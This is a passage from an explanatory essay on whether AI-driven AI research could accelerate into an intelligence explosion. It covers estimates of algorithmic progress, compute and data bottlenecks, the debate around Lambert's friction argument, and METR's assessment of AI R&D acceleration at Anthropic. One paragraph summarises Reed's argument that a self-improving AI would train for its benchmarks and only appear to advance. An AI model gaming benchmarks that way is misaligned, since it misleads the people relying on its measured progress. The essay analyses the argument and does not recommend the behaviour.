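Language models would be a better basis than image recognition, but researchers disagree on how fast the models' algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the current estimates. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that the compute needed for a given accuracy at predicting text falls by about two thirds every year. For the whole process of building a model, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 3.5 times a year, and Ho (2026) estimated 10 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated about 6 times.

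The last column of the table assumes, as in the earlier example, that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Text prediction, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Text prediction, hundreds of past models | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
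| Scores on many benchmarks | 6 times | 1.6 |
| Whole process (Ho) | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates for text prediction cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of a model's training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its own measure of pretraining, log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored much the same as GPT-4 almost three years later. In between, OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems, and nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training. An estimate limited to text prediction would have missed that progress, though it could still have registered any savings in the compute OpenAI needed to reach the same score. Pretraining scores have been improving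 again since GPT-5.3 and are now below 0.8.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because compute figures have been scarce since 2024. The older estimates are also open to dispute, because the models with the best algorithms tended to be the largest. Whitfill has argued that this correlation may have inflated the estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 about tenfold. Spread over eleven years, that correction would lower the yearly gain only from about 2.5 times to 2.

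The companies know how much compute they use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it had since 2010, algorithms would have had to improve faster than that to dominate, which fits the estimates of 6 and 10 better than those near 3. But Anthropic may have increased its compute more slowly than the industry as a whole, in which case a lower estimate would also fit Kaplan's claim.

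Every value of r in the table would be lower if research effort grew faster than assumed. For example, if efficiency and effort both rise tenfold a year, r is only one. The assumption that effort triples may already be out of date, because AI agents now do part of the work and use a fast-growing share of research compute.

### Gains that only large computers can use

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, took out one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

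Most components made less than a twofold difference to training efficiency. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's language models use, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding innovations that other researchers had measured, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this scale, or growth of about 1.5 times a year.

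Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by making the models larger. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at an easy accuracy target to 29 times at a harder one, and it reached roughly 77 times when they extrapolated to the computers of 2017. A second improvement, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on, also gives larger gains at larger scales. The team could account for a 3,360-fold gain for the computers of 2023, and these two changes made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

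Suppose a laboratory adopted the Transformer in 2017, discovered nothing afterwards, and bought more chips every year. Its algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but they would show no progress when compared with the Transformer it already had. An economist who used the LSTM comparison to estimate r would credit the researchers with gains that came from the additional chips.

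The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and the leading models of 2023 were thousands of times larger. The 3,360-fold figure therefore depends on a long extrapolation. The experiments are better evidence that the gains depend on scale than they are of the exact size of the effect in the leading models.

For a loop that runs on software alone, it matters a great deal whether algorithms can keep improving without larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability, where A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute:

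$$\text{capability} = A \times T \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms always help under the first formula, but under the second they help only until A catches up with T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing until the laboratory buys more chips. The second formula is a deliberately extreme case, and Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same history, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they knew larger computers were coming. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of the computers they had. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, because until now there has been little reward for finding them.

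### What these data can support

Counting people is a crude way to measure research effort, and the count in Bloom's data was itself indirect. Bloom and his co-authors calculated it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of college-educated men. Erdil and colleagues had trouble using these data to separate λ from β. Research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 67 years of figures were only as informative as about three independent ones. They could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

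For AI, the usual substitute is the number of people who publish papers on a subject. This count gives a student's first paper the same weight as the invention of the Transformer. It leaves out company researchers who publish nothing, as well as ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields.

These faults matter less than they seem to, because r depends only on growth rates. A count that misses half of all researchers still gives the right r if it misses half of them every year. Some likely errors make r too low by overstating how fast research effort has grown. A new field starts from almost nothing, so its own researchers grow in number faster than the wider group whose ideas it uses. If later recruits are less able than the pioneers, headcount has also grown faster than effort.

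Growth in compute has the opposite effect. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.5 times while the number of researchers doubles once. Counting only people, r is 1.5. But if compute also doubled twice and counts for half of research effort, then effort doubled 1.5 times and r is 1. If a laboratory then stops buying chips and adds only researchers, each doubling of their number yields half a doubling of efficiency, assuming the two inputs keep their equal weights. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, which may mean that one made the other possible. Partly for this reason, it does not consider its own estimates strong evidence that software alone could sustain an explosion.

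Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments at that scale. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can substitute for large ones. They add that a large AI workforce could choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result was clear.

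The work of Gundlach and colleagues bears on the second answer in two ways. A laboratory that compared designs at a single small size would have badly underestimated the Transformer. But Gundlach and colleagues detected its growing advantage by comparing small models of several sizes, which suggests that careful researchers can learn something about large scales without large computers. They knew what to look for, though, and finding an unknown algorithm this way may be harder.

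More fundamentally, the history of human research may not apply to AI researchers at all. To predict the effect of AI labour from past data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that people, chips and AI systems all affect algorithms in the same way. The Jones equation also comes from studying economies where research grew by a few percent a year, whereas full automation might multiply the research workforce by hundreds at once.

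Eth and Davidson reply that the relationship has held over wide ranges elsewhere. The costs of transistors and solar panels fell smoothly for decades while total production grew by several orders of magnitude. Those curves track production more directly than research, so they support the claim only indirectly. More recently, METR's investigators saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted the investigators' analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how they reached that conclusion.

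Some values of r now look unlikely for AI software. The figure of about 0.3 for the American economy is more than three standard errors below the chess estimate and outside the range for image recognition. Values of 3 or 4 require either the doubtful figure for SAT solvers or Eth and Davidson's full upward adjustments with a growing supply of chips. The remaining range runs from about 0.4 to about 2, with the threshold of one well inside it. The low end matches the slow progress at small scales, and the high end matches the fastest estimates for the whole process and the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware. In an automated laboratory with λ at 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would take nearly twice as long as the last if r were 0.4, and about a fifth less time if r were 2.

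## Bottlenecks and ceilings that could end an acceleration

Even an r of 2, the top of that range, would not guarantee that an automated laboratory keeps accelerating. The estimates of r describe what research effort as a whole achieves. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers, but they will have no more chips for testing their ideas until someone buys more.

### Labour without experiments

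Whether extra researchers can make up for missing experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which came up earlier for research tasks. Here it applies to research labour and compute for experiments. If σ is high, researchers can get by with fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. If σ is zero, they are like drivers at a haulage firm with ten trucks, where an eleventh driver moves no extra freight. Economists usually write total research effort as

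$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose K, L and therefore F all start at 1, and the weights are equal. If σ is below one, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Effort can then never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however many researchers the laboratory adds.

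| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses the case in the third row, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today.

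Once research effort reaches its limit, the laboratory is like one with a fixed human staff, so its progress slows whatever the value of r. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that growth could avoid this slowdown only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, people could cause an intelligence explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

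A high r can postpone the slowdown for a long time, though. Suppose one percent more labour initially adds 0.9 percent to research effort. That figure falls as labour becomes more plentiful, and the acceleration ends once r times the figure drops below one. With r at 1.2, this happens before efficiency has doubled if σ is 0.5, but only after a 19-fold gain if σ is 0.83. With r at 2, the acceleration lasts through a ninefold gain if σ is 0.5 and a 59,000-fold gain if σ is 0.83. A compute bottleneck that eventually stops the loop could therefore do so almost at once or long after the laboratory has greatly improved its algorithms.

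If σ is exactly one, there is no limit, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of what leading companies spend on research. One percent more labour then adds a third of a percent to effort, so r would have to exceed three for progress to accelerate. In their figures for OpenAI, compute grows 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which makes r slightly less than one. Dividing by three to account for labour's share lowers it to about 0.3, and the same correction brings all their other estimates below one.

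### What companies' spending reveals

Nobody has measured σ for AI research in an experiment, so Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from what companies bought. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 2.58, a cost-minimising company will use 380 times as much compute per researcher, and compute will take up a much larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, the company will use only about three times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of the budget will fall.

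Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took wages from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company had probably used. Their headcounts include employees who do no research.

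When they measured the research input as raw compute, they estimated σ from these data at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest model, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both answers come from the same trend, in which companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. A unit of compute was getting cheaper, so the rising share suggests that companies were using compute in place of labour. But large experiments were getting more expensive, because models were growing faster than compute was getting cheaper. Companies spent more on these experiments even as the price rose, so they probably could not do without them.

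Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for large experiments uses a single figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute. That figure, one to three, was reported for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. In their model, this ratio determines how many large experiments a company can run, so that number is constant throughout the data. This makes it hard to learn how companies trade experiments against labour. A later estimate puts OpenAI's 2024 ratio at nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

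The high estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when Whitfill and Wu drop the years before 2020. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. That value technically implies a limit, but with equal weights on labour and compute, research effort could still rise more than 300-fold.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. Better data alone might not settle the matter, because nobody knows whether research on larger models needs larger experiments. Short of a costly randomised trial, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the value of each depends on the other.

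Forethought's reply to the shortage of compute was that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. How much this helps also depends on whether experiments must be large. If each doubling of efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips support twice as many researchers and experiments. σ then no longer matters, and r only has to exceed one for the acceleration to continue. But if every experiment has to grow with the model, the savings go into enlarging both, and the number of experiments stays the same. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its models the same size, provided it could still find good algorithms at that size.

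According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4, would let a laboratory run many more experiments. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens. For it to matter, the AI systems doing the research would have to keep getting better at making such predictions.

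### How a growth spurt ends

Even if a laboratory can run enough experiments, AI may improve only some parts of its work. Cunningham and colleagues think this very likely and describe two ways it would turn an acceleration into a growth spurt.

In one case, the part that AI improves stops being the part that matters. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. Let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiency of each process, so that the costs are 1/A₁ and 1/A₂. Overall efficiency is then given by

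$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second process a hundred times as efficient and leaves the first unchanged, A rises to 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the laboratory's overall efficiency not quite doubles. The first tenfold improvement in A₂ raises A by 82 percent, and the second by only 9 percent. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing costs instead of working time.

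Meanwhile, the engineers responsible for the second process could have charts that accurately showed their own improvements coming faster and faster, even though nearly all of the remaining cost would be in the first process. Doubling A₁ would then nearly double A, so the laboratory would have good reason to assign its AI researchers to the first process. If they could help there too, another spurt would follow.

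The other cause is a low ceiling. A kernel is a small program that carries out one of the basic calculations in a model. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, it can improve by at most a factor of two. An AI system that doubled the kernel's efficiency in three months would be improving it at a rate of 16-fold a year, but then the gains would stop. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

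Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick and inexpensive to check. An engineer can quickly measure whether a model runs faster, but may need expensive training runs to find out whether a new architecture is better. Early gains from AI could therefore come disproportionately from work with low ceilings. In an early example from Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found algorithms that shortened a language model's training by 1 percent. That is valuable at the scale of a leading company, but a hundred successive gains of that size would cut training time by only about 63 percent. To judge whether a spurt is likely to last, an analyst would need to know which algorithms are improving and how much further each can improve.

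### Fast progress on tasks that are easy to check

A laboratory's algorithms could also keep improving at an accelerating rate while the broad capabilities most people want from AI lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow capabilities that drive this improvement could advance faster because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a lack of data might slow progress elsewhere. Such an acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually reach work that is harder to check.

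Progress would look uneven from outside. Scores on mathematics and coding tests would rise faster and faster, and the cost of running a given model might fall just as quickly, but a manager who used the same models to negotiate contracts might notice only ordinary progress.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This could be because AI is good at only a narrow range of tasks, or because firms have barely begun to use broadly capable AI. Data from firms that already use AI wherever they can would help distinguish these explanations. If even those firms saw large gains only in work that a computer can check, slow adoption would be a poor explanation for the lack of large gains in other work.

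Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI system improving itself in isolation would train for its benchmarks and only appear to approach superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In Reed's view, the system's gains would not carry over to the outside world, where progress would depend largely on using AI in real work and collecting data from that use.

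Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies to this kind of argument. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the learning algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go when trained on it. The Transformer likewise came from work on text and now handles images and sound. An automated laboratory could therefore look for an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, then apply it to other jobs with a few months' worth of data. This answers Reed only if the laboratory can find such an algorithm using the tasks it has. Forethought points out that AI research is real work, so the laboratory would have at least one way to test whether its methods work outside a benchmark.

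### Lambert's friction

Some researchers doubt that AI can do AI research well enough to keep accelerating it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that AI would become central to its own development without causing a fast takeoff. He expected a year or more of rapid progress, but thought the trend would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He identified three sources of friction.

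Lambert's first objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Andrej Karpathy had recently released autoresearch, a tool that lets AI agents run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error. Lambert accepted that agents would be good at this, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. He estimated that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, particularly without damaging other abilities. He thought the best researchers make many ideas work together, whereas agents optimise one number at a time. He remembered similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

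Lambert also expected diminishing returns from more agents. A researcher who directs three or four of them gets a lot more done. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. The last source of friction is company politics. He thought companies might let AI spend up to a million dollars a day on local improvements, but would be unlikely to give it billions of dollars' worth of compute to use without supervision.

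These frictions would slow a loop, but not all of them would stop it from accelerating. If a fifth of all AI labour is wasted in every round, each round takes longer, but the threshold for acceleration stays the same. A loop can accelerate even if waste grows with the number of agents. In the earlier laboratory with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, ten times as many agents make progress only four times as fast, so most of the added labour is wasted, yet progress still accelerates. Lambert's argument depends on his stronger claim that the gains from adding agents run out, leaving the judgement of a few researchers and the time their experiments take as the final bottleneck.

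Readers on Interconnects questioned whether that bottleneck would last. One asked whether much of AI research could be turned into tasks that are easy to check, where large numbers of agents already work well. Another asked whether the friction was inherent or would lessen as models got better at dividing research into parts. The limit of a few hundred tasks a day, for example, applies only while a person hands them out. Lambert thought AI managers would soon run into the same problem, but he gave no evidence that their limit would be similar.

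### When the human examples run out

Data could be a bottleneck even if AI researchers have good judgement and plenty of chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that this could slow self-improvement, and that the slowdown might be welcome. Ho and Whitfill add that much of what looks like progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, r would measure how quickly companies have improved both their data and their algorithms, and an automated laboratory might not keep up that pace.

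Forethought concluded that data bottlenecks would slow a software explosion but not prevent one. It is least concerned about the quantity of data, because better algorithms need less data and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Data quality is harder to improve, and companies now do it mostly by drawing on what people already know. They filter poor text out of their training data, pay former bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and turn existing software into practice problems. Once AI is better than the best people, it can no longer improve by copying them. It can still improve in other ways, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but it would have to use scarce compute to create better examples than any that exist.

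A self-improving AI might also struggle to use its own inventions, a problem that Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. An AI that invented a replacement would have no such material to learn from, and current models need far more examples than people do. An AI that matched human researchers on familiar methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it had just discovered. It could write its own tutorials, or develop ways to learn from fewer examples, but both would take time and compute.

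Forethought argues that neither problem affects whether progress accelerates, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each now takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. But the argument does not establish that this multiplier stays constant. Checking superhuman work might take longer as the work gets more advanced. If the multiplier grew by 40 percent with each step, from 1.5 to 2.1 to 2.94, the steps would take 18, 18.9 and 19.8 months, and progress would no longer accelerate.

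Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research judgement. It also concedes that some algorithms work well only in larger models trained on more data. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of algorithmic progress, r would also halve, which could very plausibly block the explosion. Forethought classes this as a compute bottleneck, so its optimism about data does not apply to this problem.

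### When revenue buys the missing input

Most of these bottlenecks depend on the supply of chips or data staying fixed, but companies can increase both through the slower loop of investing their AI revenue. Cunningham and colleagues say this is self-evidently happening already. The loop doesn't require AI to transform the whole economy, because a single company can finance its own from its revenue.

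A laboratory with so much AI labour that experiments alone determine its progress could keep improving its algorithms by buying more chips. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of its chips supports 1.2 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If its chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with an estimate for all AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the improvement in its algorithms settles at about fourfold a year. That progress is fast, but it accelerates only if the chip stock grows at an increasing rate.

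For purchases to accelerate, better models have to bring in enough additional money. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three parts, which must add up to more than one:

- the software loop, in which more capable AI improves algorithms
- revenue spent on training compute and data, which raises capability directly
- revenue spent on chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improves algorithms

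Suppose the software loop contributes 0.6, so it would fade without other contributions. If capability rises in proportion to training compute, and one percent more capability brings in 0.25 percent more revenue, spending on training compute contributes 0.25. If one percent more research chips speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5 percent, and β is 0.5, spending on those chips contributes another 0.25. The total is 1.1, so the combined loop accelerates. If revenue responded only half as strongly to capability, the total would be 0.85 and the loop would fade.

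Nobody has good estimates of that response. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much AI capabilities raise economic output. They cite research suggesting that consumers get much more value from chatbots than AI companies collect in revenue, so a very useful model doesn't necessarily bring in enough money to buy a correspondingly large supply of chips. The condition also assumes that purchases of chips and data grow in proportion to revenue, which shortages of power or capital could prevent.

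The six-year simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues depends on loops of this kind across the whole economy. It assumes that AI does 5 percent of the work in other sectors, which looks modest, but also that software research is fully automated from the start. The simulation therefore does not address Lambert's main objection, because human researchers' judgement never limits its software progress.

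Ord's point about generation time matters even more for physical investment than for software. A loop that has to earn revenue, order chips, build factories and connect them to a power supply takes far longer to complete, so the investment that relieves a compute bottleneck may arrive well after software progress has slowed.

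## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

Most measurements up to late 2026 show AI progress speeding up, whereas it should have begun to slow if bottlenecks were already holding research back. That doesn't prove AI caused the speedup, because a company that uses AI in its research may also have bought more chips, hired more people or found a better way to train its models.

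### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

The best-documented speedup in AI progress began before AI could have contributed much to research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began growing 90 percent faster. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent, starting in October 2024. Claude Opus 3, released shortly before April 2024, had a time horizon of about four minutes, so models of that generation could do very little research unaided.

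A likelier cause is a change in method. In 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies also relied more on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

Where a trend seems to bend depends on the curve fitted to it, so *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) used a more demanding test: how well different curves predict later data. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code under tight restrictions. They used each curve to predict the next six months from the earlier data alone, then added one more data point and repeated the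 test. A curve that bends only to follow noise in the old data tends to predict poorly.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, but some of them, such as a hyperbola, imply that the pace keeps rising, rather than that it rose once.

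WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their recent training on work of that kind. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The essay *General capability* points out that people design benchmarks around the models they have, so the ECI and the time horizon might both have shown a speed-up in 2024 because of how people build such tests. In that case, their agreement would not independently confirm that AI progress sped up.

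Growth in a combined measure can speed up even when growth in each of its parts does not. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it was rising. An index of the best model from any company could speed up for a similar reason, if a faster-improving company overtakes the leader.

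### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR's time horizons have continued to lengthen faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling about every 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The table compares this with figures from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Period | Time horizon doubles about every | Growth in a year |
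|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 110 days | 10-fold |

The comparison is imperfect because METR's 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which it needed since the best models could already do nearly all of the old ones. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from the lower limit to the upper one would take about 13 months. A METR researcher quoted by Understanding AI called the measurement "extremely noisy".

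Noise in one model's score has less effect on a trend fitted to many models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The true trend could still be steeper than estimated if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most able human testers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

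A steeper trend on these tasks may still be weak evidence of progress on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work from the same update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

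AI progress also looks less dramatic in everyday research than on benchmarks. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore probably under three hours for this work, whereas the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. His claim that there is a large gap is well supported. Whether it is growing is harder to judge, because OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement.

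Counting what people and AI systems discover avoids the choice of a capability scale altogether. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush took this approach in August 2026. In an entry in METR's *Notes*, they examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. Such records have difficulties of their own. The number of security flaws found in a month depends on how many people are looking, and a simple count gives a minor lemma the same weight as a famous theorem. Of the three fields, only algorithms feed directly back into AI research. Still, discoveries can reveal changes that scores miss. METR noted that AI's mathematics scores had not sped up much even as AI was helping to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

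### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these public measurements can show how much of the speed-up AI caused. Measuring that requires a company's internal records. METR's staff examined Anthropic's from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also held about fifteen interviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access and free use of their models.

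METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the project staff agreed that the rate had roughly doubled, but the team remained divided and uncertain. The team had not expected a large acceleration, because with diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, other inputs would normally have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

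The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed scores rising about twice as fast as before.

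METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it warned that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 80 percent is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

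People at Anthropic told the investigators that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. One said researchers had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Claude was also starting to do more alone. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude was completing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under supervision, by August, up from almost none earlier in the year.

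Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported on average that they got about 12 times as much done as they would without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster researcher does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's reliance on a similar survey, citing its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in estimating how much AI helps them.

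The investigators also looked for anything likely to stop further progress within twelve months. They found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more information, and they said they were not confident in it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly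 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

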